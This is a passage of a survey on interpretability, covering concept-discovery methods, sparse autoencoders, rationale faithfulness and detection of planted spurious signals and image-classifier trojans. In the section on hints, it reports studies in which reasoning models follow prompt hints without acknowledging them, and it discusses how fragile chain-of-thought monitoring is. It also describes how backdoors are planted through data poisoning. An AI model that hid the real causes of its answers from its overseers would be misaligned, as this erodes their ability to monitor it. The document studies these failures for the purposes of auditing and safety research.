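All these methods need someone to name the concept in advance. Network Dissection uses a list of concepts, TCAV needs example pictures, and a bottleneck model needs labelled concepts for training. TCAV could probably have confirmed that the horse classifier used a copyright tag, but only if someone had suspected the tag and collected pictures of it. Likewise, an auditor who tests a language model for flattery may learn nothing about whether the model favours one country's interests.

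ACE, introduced in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019), needs no list of concepts because it collects candidates from the images themselves. *ConceptExplainer* (2022), which describes an interactive tool built on ACE, gives typical settings. ACE takes 50 images of a class and cuts each one three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, for a total of 7,250 pieces. It then sorts the pieces into 10 groups by their activations in one layer of the network. TCAV can then filter out meaningless groups.

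A user might discover a group of copyright tags this way without having thought to look for them. As with SpRAy, a person still has to interpret the groups, and the method can't find a feature missing from the images. ACE also finds only concepts that appear as patches of an image, so it would have difficulty with something like a patient's age, which affects the whole X-ray.

Later methods addressed other weaknesses. *Explainable AI for clinical risk prediction* (2023) describes ConceptSHAP, which selects a set of concepts by how well their scores can reconstruct the model's output. Without this test, ten sensible-looking concepts might still omit most of what the model uses. Another method, CaCE, generates versions of an image with and without a concept and compares the model's outputs.

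### How sparse autoencoders work

Sparse autoencoders also find concepts without a list, but they work on activations directly, so they can be used on language models. An autoencoder is a small network that learns to describe an activation h and then rebuild it from the description. *EasySteer* (2025), a framework for controlling language models, gives the standard form:

f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

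The description f has many more entries than h, and training pushes most of them to zero for any one input. A common way to do this is to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation, and the second penalises descriptions that use many or large entries. Each entry is called a feature, and its column in W₂ is a direction in activation space, like TCAV's concept vector.

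Suppose a layer has two units and the autoencoder has learned three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It could describe the activation (3, 4) as 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, or as 5 times the third. Both are exact, but the entries add up to 7 in the first description and 5 in the second, so the second has the lower penalty. The autoencoder can thus represent a concept spread over both units, and it can represent more concepts than the layer has units. Network Dissection would have missed this concept because it examines one unit at a time.

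With TCAV, a user chooses a concept and then looks for its direction. The main change with an autoencoder is that this order is reversed. It first produces thousands of directions, and another language model then labels each one, usually after reading texts that activate it. An investigator can look at which features are active when a model gives a suspicious answer and may find one that nobody would have thought to test. They can also add a feature's direction to the model's activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

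These advantages depend on the features and their labels being right. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, lists dead features, duplicates and features that vary between training runs among the known problems. An autoencoder may also lack a feature for a hidden behaviour if none of its training texts trigger that behaviour.

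### Comparing autoencoders with simple directions

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared autoencoders with simpler methods on two sizes of Gemma 2, a language model with 2 or 9 billion parameters. They used two layers of each model and 500 concepts per layer. For each concept they prepared 144 training examples, half of which contained it. The simplest method, difference-in-means, needs only these examples:

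w = average activation with the concept − average activation without it

In one test, each method had to detect the concept in new texts, including difficult ones that used a related word in another sense, such as a text about a river bank if the concept was banks that lend money. The other test was steering, which means changing the model's activations as it writes so that the concept appears in its answer. Difference-in-means does this by replacing each activation h with h + αw, where α sets the strength. A language model then gave the answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 gave 1.5, and a single 0 made the score 0.

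Difference-in-means was among the best methods for detection. For steering, prompting the model to include the concept worked best, followed by fine-tuning. Autoencoders did worse than difference-in-means on both tests. This is surprising because Wu and colleagues took the concepts from the autoencoders' labels, which should have given the autoencoders an advantage.

The labels may be part of the problem. In a partial rebuttal, *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled examples to choose and relabel the autoencoders' features. The autoencoders then came close to LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added parameters, on AxBench's steering test. This suggests that the autoencoders contained useful directions that the original labels didn't help people find. But someone has to name a concept before labelling examples of it, so this method gives up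 the autoencoder's main advantage over a simple direction.

Neither comparison tests whether autoencoders can find a concept nobody has named. An auditor with a specific suspicion and some examples should probably start with difference-in-means or a linear classifier, which need less compute and did better in AxBench. The case for autoencoders is stronger when the auditor has no suspicion to test, and researchers have used them this way to audit a language model with a hidden objective.

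### What alignment researchers inherited and reinvented

Alignment researchers now use concept directions to monitor and steer language models. The linear probe in AxBench is essentially TCAV's concept vector, since both come from a linear classifier trained on activations from examples with and without a concept. Steering also resembles TCAV's derivative, which measures the effect of a tiny step along the direction, except that steering takes a large step and the model continues from the changed activations.

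It is harder to say how much of this came from explainable AI. According to Barez and colleagues, computer vision and language processing researchers often worked separately on similar questions, and language researchers had their own tradition of training classifiers on activations. Sparse autoencoders build directly on decades of work in sparse coding and dictionary learning, which also describe data with a few elements from a large set. ACE had a similar aim, but this history suggests that autoencoders were a separate solution to the problem of having to name concepts in advance.

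Researchers also had to redevelop some of the checks. TCAV compared its concepts with random ones in 2017, and Adebayo and colleagues compared trained networks with random networks in 2018. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites another 2026 paper that proposes "sanity checks" for autoencoders and examines whether autoencoders beat random baselines.

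## Rationales: highlighted words and written reasons from language models

Concept methods produce directions or scores that someone then has to interpret. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI concerned with text, have also tried to get a model's reasons in words, which they call rationales. An extractive rationale is a part of the input text picked out as the reason for a prediction, and a free-text rationale is a new sentence that gives the reason. Current language models write long passages of reasoning before they answer. This text may look like a good reason for the answer but have little to do with how the model reached it, a problem NLP researchers already had with highlighted words.

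### Selecting words from a beer review

In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) used about 1.5 million reviews from a website where people rate a beer's appearance, smell and palate separately. They trained two networks together. The generator reads the whole review and selects some of its words, and the encoder predicts the rating from those words alone. If the encoder predicts five stars for appearance from the words "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color", a reader can see what the prediction was based on.

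Nobody told the generator which words to select. Training adjusted both networks to minimise

(prediction − rating)² + λ₁ Σ zₜ + λ₂ Σ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

where zₜ is 1 if the generator selects word t and 0 if it doesn't. The first sum counts the selected words. The second counts the places where a selection starts or stops, so it favours phrases over scattered words. With λ₁ = 0.01 and λ₂ = 0.02, for example, three neighbouring words in the middle of a review cost 0.03 + 0.04 = 0.07. Three scattered words cost 0.03 + 0.12 = 0.15, so they are worth selecting only if they reduce the squared error by at least 0.08 more.

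For 994 reviews, people had noted which aspect of the beer each sentence described. The table shows how many of the selected words came from sentences about the right aspect.

| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on words and word pairs | 38.3% | 21.6% | 24.9% |
| Network that weights words instead of selecting them | 80.6% | 88.4% | 65.3% |
| Generator and encoder | 96.3% | 95.1% | 80.2% |

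This is a good test because a network could have predicted the appearance rating partly from praise of the smell, since beers that look good usually smell good too.

### How two networks can develop a code

The encoder receives only the selected words, but this doesn't guarantee that the rationale is faithful, because the generator has access to the whole review. The generator could classify the review itself, then select only the first word if the review is negative and only the last if it is positive. The encoder can learn this code and predict every rating correctly. The rationale is then short and sufficient for the prediction, but it doesn't explain why the review counts as negative, because the generator had already classified it using the full text.

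*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) calls this degeneration and gives a milder case from real data. A reviewer had described a beer as cloudy, "pretty gross" and like swamp water. Lei and colleagues' method selected "really cloudy lots", "yellow", "no" and "no". In another version, the generator received a predicted label first, then selected a full stop followed by "looks", then "no" and "no". Receiving the label makes it easier for the generator to encode it in the selection. Concept bottleneck models have the same weakness when a score for "black wings" carries information about the species.

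The proposed remedy is a third network that tries to predict the label from the words the generator left out. Training then adds a penalty for the generator:

max(Lₚ − L꜀ + h, 0)

Lₚ is the prediction error from the selected words, L꜀ is the error from the remaining words, and h is the required gap between them. Under the first-word code, the remaining text still contains "swamp water", so both errors are low. If both are 0.1 and h is 0.5, the penalty is 0.5. If the generator selects all the informative words and L꜀ rises to 0.7, the penalty falls to zero. With the third network, the method selected "cloudy", "lots", "pretty gross" and "no lacing". The researchers proved that a selection with all the desired properties minimises the full training objective, although this doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

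### The dispute over attention weights

Many text networks already contain numbers that look like a rationale. A recurrent network reads a text word by word and produces activations hₜ for each word. An attention layer then computes weights αₜ that add up to 1, and the prediction depends on the weighted average Σ αₜhₜ. Researchers often drew these weights as a heatmap over the text and took the words with the largest weights as the reasons for the prediction.

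Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this in three ways. They first used rank correlation to compare attention with gradients and with the effect of deleting each word. The average correlation with gradients was about 0.44 for film reviews. For messages about hockey or baseball, it was 0.07 for one class and 0.21 for the other. With a simpler network that processes each word separately, the correlations rose to about 0.67 for film reviews and above 0.7 for the messages.

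Jain and Wallace then shuffled the weights among the words and found many cases where the prediction barely changed, even if one word had originally received most of the weight. Finally, they searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that kept the prediction almost the same. In one negative film review, the network gave a high weight to "waste", but they found other weights that emphasised "was" and led to the same prediction.

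A recurrent network mixes information from neighbouring words into each hₜ, which probably explains much of this. Suppose it has spread the meaning of a review so evenly that each word's hₜ would give a score of −3 on its own. Any weights that add up to 1 will also give −3, so the weights don't reveal which words made the score negative.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights directly, separately for each text. A real network computes these weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the model, so it may be unable to produce the altered weights. Jain and Wallace acknowledged this limit. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be one explanation among several.

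They first checked whether the networks needed attention. Giving every word equal weight lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, only from 0.964 to 0.960 on a set of news articles, but from 0.775 to 0.706 when the task was to find diabetes in hospital records. Shuffling the weights is therefore a poor test of attention on the news articles, because the network hardly uses it there. They also trained the same network eight times from different random starting points. For some texts, the attention weights varied so much between runs that the alternatives Jain and Wallace had found looked less remarkable.

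Next, they succeeded in training a single network to make the same predictions as the original with attention weights far from the original's. They then tested whether the new weights meant anything outside the network that produced them, by giving the weights to a simple network that sees each word without its neighbours. The table shows the simple network's F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Long film reviews | Short film reviews |
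|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.863 | 0.812 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.888 | 0.817 |
| The original network | 0.753 | 0.905 | 0.824 |
| The network trained to have different weights | 0.503 | 0.700 | 0.592 |

The original weights helped the simple network more than weights it learned itself, so they contain information about which words matter. The alternative weights were much less useful, except on a fourth task about anaemia, where they were as useful as the originals.

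Both papers seem right about different claims. Attention weights are not arbitrary, and they can point a reader to relevant words. But two networks can make nearly the same predictions with very different weights, so a heatmap of the weights can't establish why a network made a prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter deliberately trained a network to do this, and that result should worry an auditor most, because it shows that a developer could change the apparent reasons without much effect on the answers.

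Later researchers looked for better uses of attention. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) describes an experiment by Serrano and Smith, who removed words in order of importance and recorded how quickly the decision flipped. It flipped sooner when they ranked words by attention weight multiplied by its gradient than by attention weight alone. According to *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), some researchers now argue that whether attention works as an explanation depends heavily on the task.

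### Measuring a rationale by deleting it

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, combined seven datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each answer, and proposed two measures of faithfulness. Let m(x) be the probability that a model gives its predicted class after reading the full text x, and let r be the rationale:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

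Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.90 that a film review is negative. Without the rationale, the probability drops to 0.30, and with the rationale alone, it is 0.85. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. A good rationale has high comprehensiveness because the prediction depends on those words, and sufficiency close to zero because it depends on little else. The name "sufficiency" is confusing because a lower score means a more sufficient rationale.

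These measures would expose the first-word code if applied to an ordinary classifier that reads the whole review. Deleting the first word would hardly change its prediction, so comprehensiveness would be about 0. The measures can also give a good rationale a low score. If a review contains both "awful" and "boring" and either is enough for the model, deleting only "awful" may change nothing, even though the model used it. Deleting words also produces unnatural texts, the same problem as with blurring parts of a photograph.

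Some methods give every word a score and don't select a rationale. For these, DeYoung and colleagues deleted or kept the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and averaged the results. They compared several methods on the same model for each dataset. These are the results for film reviews:

| Method | Agreement with people's evidence | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
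|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random order | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention agreed best with people on five of the seven datasets, while LIME had the highest comprehensiveness, a measure of faithfulness, on six. LIME has an advantage on that measure, which is also calculated by removing words. Still, the results show that plausibility (how well a method matches human judgement) and faithfulness (how well it identifies the words that affected the model) can rank the same methods differently.

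DeYoung and colleagues did not apply these two measures to systems like the one from Lei and colleagues, because they considered such systems inherently faithful: we know which words the second network received. They added in a footnote that this assumes the two networks are independent, which may not be true of networks trained together.

### Explanations written as sentences

A reader who sees only highlighted words has to work out why they matter. In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) therefore collected written explanations for 570,000 pairs of sentences, each labelled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In one pair, the first sentence says that an adult is holding a stick and the second says that an adult is walking away empty-handed. The label is "contradiction", and the explanation is that someone holding a stick is using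 their hands.

The original dataset has a well-known flaw. Words like "nobody" and "sleeping" appear mostly in contradictions, so a network that sees only the second sentence can get 67% of the labels right. Camburu and colleagues trained a network to write explanations from the second sentence alone. Only about 7 of its first 100 explanations were correct, while a similar network that predicted labels got 66 right on the same 100 examples. Correct explanations are therefore much harder to produce from this shortcut than correct labels. But a network that writes good explanations might still use the shortcut to choose its label and both sentences to write its explanation.

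The researchers compared two orders of predicting and explaining. In the first, a network predicted the label and then wrote an explanation. In the second, one network wrote an explanation, and a separately trained network predicted the label from the explanation alone. The researchers graded 100 explanations from each version by hand. For the label-first version, they counted only the 80 that came with a correct label.

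| Order | Correct labels | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Label first | 84.0% | 34.7% |
| Explanation first | 81.6% | 49.8% |
| Explanation first, with attention | 81.7% | 64.3% |

Writing the explanation before the label lowered accuracy by about two points but produced better explanations. Part of the improvement may come from how the researchers selected the versions to test, because they picked the label-first version for its label accuracy and the others for the quality of their text.

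Camburu and colleagues concluded that with the explanation-first system, we can be more confident that correct labels have the right reasons. This is partly justified, because the label does depend on the explanation. But the system got more labels right than explanations, so some correct labels probably came from bad explanations. The system may have relied on an explanation's phrasing, which can suggest the label even when the content is wrong. A network could predict the label from the human explanations alone with 96.8% accuracy, and people often wrote things like "child does not imply daughter" when the first sentence neither proved nor ruled out the second.

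*Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations* (Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues, 2019) introduced a way to search for inputs that lead a model to give contradictory explanations. For example, a model might explain one answer with "there is a dog in the image" and another answer about the same image with "there is no dog in the image". The search found a significant number of contradictions in a model that explained its decisions about sentence pairs. Camburu's thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), notes that a contradiction doesn't prove that either explanation is unfaithful. The model's decisions may themselves be inconsistent, in which case both explanations could describe them correctly.

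Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction between faithfulness and plausibility is especially important for written explanations, because a network that learns from human explanations learns to write what people find convincing. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (2020) examines a partial check, which is whether the label and the explanation vary together. If a change to the input reverses the label but barely changes the explanation, the explanation probably had little to do with the label. If both change, they may still have changed for separate reasons, so association is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

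### Hints that models follow without mentioning them

Large language models made this problem common. They often do better when they write out their steps before answering, which is called chain of thought, and readers naturally take those steps as the reasons for the answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that a bias in the prompt could distort the reasoning without the model mentioning it. The same year, Lanham and colleagues altered the written steps to see whether the answer depended on them.

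By 2025, researchers were running similar tests on reasoning models, which produce a long "thinking" text before the answer that users see. They put a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that the user believes the answer to a multiple-choice question is C when it is actually B. If the model answers C, they check whether its thinking text mentions the user's belief. A careful argument for C that leaves out that belief is plausible but omits a cause of the answer. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), this work found that reasoning models also fail to acknowledge the influence of hints.

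A larger test in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) used 498 questions on general knowledge and advanced science, six kinds of misleading hint and 12 models with publicly available parameters. It covered 10,506 cases in which a model gave the wrong answer suggested by the hint. The study compared the thinking text with the final answer to find cases where the hint came up in the first but not in the second. This kind of divergence occurred in 55.4% of cases, but the rate differed enormously between models:

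| Model | Cases | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Step-3.5-Flash | 757 | 94.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 819 | 93.0% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 1,018 | 88.3% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 609 | 58.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,208 | 23.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1,324 | 19.6% |

A developer who can read the thinking text may therefore learn about an influence that the user would never see. The figures don't measure how often the hint was missing from both texts. Some cases may not be due to the hint, because a model can choose the same wrong answer without it and then has nothing to disclose.

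The result also depends on the method used to decide what counts as an acknowledgement. In "Lie to Me", the language model Claude Sonnet classified 69.7% of the reasoning as faithful, while an automatic method that combined text patterns with another language model gave 82.6%. The two methods differed most, by 43 percentage points, on hints that appeal to the model's tendency to please the user. A single faithfulness rate therefore means little without a description of how it was judged. In every family of models, the reasoning disclosed social pressure less often than hints that involved breaking a rule, which makes a tendency to flatter harder to detect by reading a model's reasoning.

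*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) comes closer to a test of association. It compares the reasoning a model gave when it answered the same question in opposite ways under two conditions, after removing statements about where the answer came from. Pairs with opposite answers were 96% as similar as pairs with the same answer. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning became significantly less similar when its answer changed. High similarity isn't conclusive by itself, because two arguments about one question share many words and a single "not" can reverse the conclusion. But the difference was so small that a reader could easily miss what had changed the answer.

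### When the reasoning is part of the computation

The older systems differ in what their answers are computed from, and this determines how their rationales can mislead.

| System | What the answer is computed from | How the rationale can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Label first, then explanation | The full input | The explanation has no effect on the label |
| Generator and encoder | The selected words | The selection can be a code for the answer |
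| Explanation first, then label | The explanation | Its phrasing can reveal the label even if its content is wrong |
| Language model that reasons before answering | The question and the reasoning | The answer can depend on something in the question that the reasoning omits |

A language model uses the words it has already written to compute each new one, so reasoning written before the answer can affect the answer. On a long calculation, the model may be unable to get the right answer without writing down intermediate results. The text then has to contain at least some of the computation behind the answer, which is an advantage over the label-first explanations in e-SNLI. But the model can still read the question when it answers, so it isn't limited to the reasons it has written down, unlike the network that predicted labels from explanations alone.

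ERASER's deletion method can separate these cases. Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 0.90 after writing out its reasoning. If deleting the reasoning lowers the probability to 0.20 on a maths problem, the answer depended on that reasoning. If the probability only falls to 0.88 on a question with a hint, the reasoning contributed very little. Deleting the hint could then show what did determine the answer, as removing the copyright tag did for the horse classifier. But someone has to suspect the hint first, and in these tests the researchers had put it there themselves.

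By 2020, NLP researchers knew that convincing reasons could be false, that two networks could hide an answer in an innocent-looking selection of words, and that a developer could train a network to keep its predictions while changing its apparent reasons. They had also found ways to test for some of this by deleting text. Safety researchers could use these ideas when they began to monitor the reasoning of language models for signs of bad behaviour. However, the earlier work was mostly about small classifiers, such as those for beer reviews, which gain nothing by concealing their reasons. A language model under investigation might benefit from concealing its reasons, and it can also write its reasoning with a reader in mind.

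This kind of monitoring may also become less reliable as models change. According to Gizmodo, a mid-2025 paper with several OpenAI coauthors called chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with its new model GPT-6 Astra, says that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Looped Transformers run text through some of the same layers repeatedly, so they can do more computation before writing the next word. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts feared OpenAI's use of this design would encourage other companies to take it further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning steps at all. Deletion tests could give developers some warning. If new models solve the same hard problems almost as well after developers delete their written reasoning, more of the computation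 is happening where a reader can't see it.

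## Can explanations reveal a planted defect the user does not know about?

Researchers can train a model with a deliberate fault and check whether explanations reveal it. For example, they might paste a hospital's tag onto every hand X-ray from one age group, so that a network learns to recognise the group by the tag. The result depends heavily on what the user knows. A user who already suspects the tag can choose X-rays that have one and look at the heatmaps, but a user who suspects nothing has to notice the tag without help, as an auditor would have to notice a hidden objective.

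### Four kinds of bug

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested attribution methods on four bugs, mostly using networks that distinguished birds from dogs.

| Bug | What the researchers did | What the heatmaps showed |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious feature | Put all the birds on a sky background and all the dogs in a bamboo forest | The background was important |
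| Wrong labels | Swapped the labels of 10% of the training images | Almost no sign of the wrong labels |
| Damaged model | Reset some of the weights | Some methods that alter backpropagation did not react to changes in the upper layers |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Gave a network images unlike its training data | Sometimes much the same as for a network trained on such images |

The spurious background was the clearest success. The network had certainly learned to use it, because it gave 97% of pictures of sky or bamboo with no animal the label that went with that background. But the explanation methods' scores depended on which heatmap was treated as correct. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies when noise is added to the image, scored only 0.075 out of 1 when the correct heatmap gave all the importance to the background. It scored 0.98, the best of 15 methods, under a looser standard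 that weighted the background by the heatmap for the same background without an animal.

To test wrong labels, the researchers compared heatmaps of the same image from two networks, one trained with the image's correct label and the other with the wrong label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method. Methods that trace an output back to training examples may be better suited to finding wrong labels. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) describes an experiment by Koh and Liang in which such a method helped uncover flipped labels.

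Fifty-four people then acted as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier. They saw heatmaps from one of three methods and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the classifier. The median ratings for the three methods were 4, 4 and 3 when the classifier was sound, and 2, 2 and 3 when it relied on the background. Most participants noticed that the faulty classifier's heatmaps marked unexpected places, but some recommended it anyway. Participants firmly rejected the classifier trained on wrong labels, mainly because its predictions were wrong.

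### Tags, stripes and a blurred background

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, then studied faults that the user doesn't know about. They planted three signals, each in the training images of only one class: a hospital tag, vertical stripes and a slight blur of the background. The tasks were to estimate age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds.

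To confirm that a network had learned a signal, they added the signal to images that the network had not assigned to the signal's class. The network's "spurious score" was the fraction of these images that it then assigned to that class, so 900 out of 1,000 gave a score of 0.9. They called a network spurious if it scored above 0.85 and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and class.

They compared the explanations in three ways:

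- **Known signal:** Does the spurious network's explanation of an image with the signal match the correct one, which gives all the importance to the signal?
- **Cause for concern:** Do the spurious and normal networks' explanations look alike on images without the signal? If so, a user who has only such images has little chance of noticing the fault.
- **False alarm:** Does the normal network's explanation of an image with the signal look as if the network relied on it?

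The paper measures similarity between heatmaps with SSIM, counting 0.2 to 0.4 as weak and above 0.75 as high. These results are for hand X-rays. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image.

| Method | Known tag | False alarm: normal network's match with the "tag" explanation | Cause for concern: spurious and normal networks, no tag | Known blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
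| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.13 |

All four methods marked the tag when the network relied on it, but they also marked it to a considerable extent when the network ignored it. For dog breeds, the gradient's false-alarm score (0.76) was higher than its score for a real fault (0.71). A user who sees a highlighted tag therefore can't conclude that the network uses it, which agrees with Clark and colleagues' watermark experiments. None of the methods reliably showed the blur, even to someone looking for it.

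The cause-for-concern scores are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the methods don't reveal an unknown tag. But three of the four scores are low, so the spurious and normal networks' heatmaps did differ on X-rays without tags. Part of the difference may be ordinary variation, since two sound networks trained from different starting points also produce different heatmaps. A user also normally has only one network, and can't tell from its heatmaps what a sound network's would look like.

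### Concepts and influential training examples

They also tested TCAV, which detected the tag and the stripes when given them as concepts, and gave no false alarms, but had difficulty with the blur. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the scores for the spurious and normal networks were statistically indistinguishable. ACE collects its own concepts, which might have made it unnecessary to name the tag, but its segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the images they tried, and it was ineffective for stripes and blur.

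The remaining method ranks training examples by their influence on a prediction. For a test example t and a training example i, the influence is

I(t, i) = −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(i)

where L is the model's error on an example, ∇L is its gradient with respect to the parameters, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training error. In a model with one parameter, if the gradients are 2 and 3 and H is 6, the influence is −2 × 3 / 6 = −1. Giving the training example slightly more weight would reduce the error on the test example. The calculation is difficult for large networks, so the researchers applied it to simpler linear models trained to imitate them.

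When the test image was a tagged X-ray, the most influential training examples for the network that relied on the tag included more tagged X-rays. But the user had to choose a tagged X-ray first. A common quality measure for such rankings is the share of top examples from the same class as the test image. This share also rose when the network relied on the tag, which makes sense because all the tagged training images belong to one class. A faulty network's explanations can therefore score better than a sound network's.

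### What 200 people noticed

The researchers then asked 200 people to rate dog-breed classifiers from 1 to 5, as in the 2020 study. About half the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group that the classifier might rely on spurious signals and did not warn the other group. The table gives the median ratings. A lower rating for the spurious classifier is better.

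| What participants saw | Normal, not told | Normal, told | Spurious, not told | Spurious, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the participants who had TCAV scores and knew about possible signals rejected the spurious classifier. Among those who had not been warned, heatmaps and TCAV scores still lowered the rating of the spurious classifier from 4 to 3 and left the rating of the normal one at 4. But a rating of 3 means undecided, and a company relying on it might well sell the classifier.

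### Information that people cannot see

A few months later, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They replaced the human user with a classifier that predicts whether an explanation came from a spurious or a normal network. If the classifier succeeds, the explanations must contain some information about the fault, whether or not a person could see it.

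For each planted signal (a small square, a stripe or noise), the researchers trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks to recognise simple shapes. They then trained a classifier to tell the two kinds of network apart by their explanations, using 70 networks of each kind, and tested it on the remaining 60 networks. In theory, the classifier's error gives an estimate, in bits, of how far apart the two sets of explanations are. Real classifiers fall short of this ideal, so the researchers report the classifier's accuracy as the Explainer Divergence Score, where 0.5 is chance. The table gives the scores on the two datasets, dSprites and 3dshapes.

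| Explanation | Square | Stripe | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.80 and 1.00 | 0.83 and 1.00 | 0.72 and 0.99 |
| Influential training examples | 0.89 and 0.68 | 0.88 and 0.87 | 0.80 and 0.70 |
| Extracted concepts | 0.72 and 0.60 | 0.71 and 0.72 | 0.74 and 0.57 |

The most surprising result came from 3dshapes images without the signal, from classes unrelated to it. People could see nothing obviously wrong in the heatmaps, yet the classifier identified the spurious networks almost perfectly. The same test was much harder on dSprites, where the classifier scored between 0.59 and 0.69.

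Cardozo and colleagues also criticised the earlier measures. They made artificial heatmaps that were either ideal or pure noise, and these scored 1.000 and 0.965 on the known-signal measure. Their own score separated the two clearly, at 0.82 and 0.51. The high known-signal score for noise may be partly due to Cardozo's simple images, because Adebayo and colleagues found an SSIM close to zero when they compared random images about the size of their own X-rays.

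The two studies are compatible because they use "unknown" differently. Adebayo's participants had one classifier and no examples of the fault. The EDS classifier was trained on explanations from 140 networks, each labelled by whether it had learned the planted signal. Somebody therefore had to know the fault and plant it 70 times before the EDS classifier could recognise it in a new network. The EDS classifier might also have picked up some other consistent difference between the two groups of networks, as the COVID-19 detectors did with X-rays from different hospitals.

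An auditor could still use the idea by planting many kinds of fault in small models and training a detector on the explanations. The important test would be on a kind of fault left out of the detector's training.

### Twelve trojans in an image classifier

The signals in these studies appeared on many training images, but some faults are almost never visible in ordinary data. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 such faults in a network trained on ImageNet. They used backdoors, also called trojans, of three types:

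- **Patches:** a smiley emoji pasted anywhere in a picture made the network answer "bullfrog" 96% of the time.
- **Styles:** redrawing a picture with the texture of elephant skin made it answer "ice cream" every time.
- **Natural features:** a real fork in the picture made it answer "cicada" 31% of the time.

Each patch or style trojan was planted by altering one training image in 3,000. The network's accuracy on clean images fell by only 2.9 percentage points, so an ordinary test would have given little warning.

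They first tested 16 attribution methods under favourable conditions, using images that already contained a patch. They measured how well the heatmaps from each method, and from an edge detector, correlated with a map that was 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the image and records how the output changes, consistently beat the edge detector. Five other methods were modestly better than the edge detector on average.

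The results depend on the measure. Casper also scored the heatmaps by the average difference between each pixel's value and the correct value. On this measure, most methods usually beat the edge detector, but all except occlusion nearly always did worse than a blank map of zeros. The blank map does well because a patch covers only about 8% of the image, so its average error is just 0.08. A heatmap with 1 on the patch and 0.1 everywhere else has an average error of 0.09, even though it shows the patch clearly and correlates perfectly with the correct map.

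Casper makes a similar point himself. A heatmap can alert a person without matching the trigger exactly, so scoring worse than the blank map doesn't prove it uninformative. But the blank map is easy to beat, since marking only a single pixel of the patch would be enough. Comparing correlation scores with the edge detector's seems fairer, and most methods still do poorly.

### Building the trigger from the network

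Feature synthesis needs no images that contain the trigger. The researcher chooses an output, such as "cicada", and searches for an image feature that makes the network produce it. One version starts with a random patch, pastes it into many pictures at random positions, and repeatedly adjusts its pixels to make "cicada" more likely. These patches are often hard to recognise, so other versions adjust an image generator instead. Casper and colleagues also introduced SNAFUE, which searches about 265,000 natural image patches for those that affect the network's activations in a similar way to the synthetic ones.

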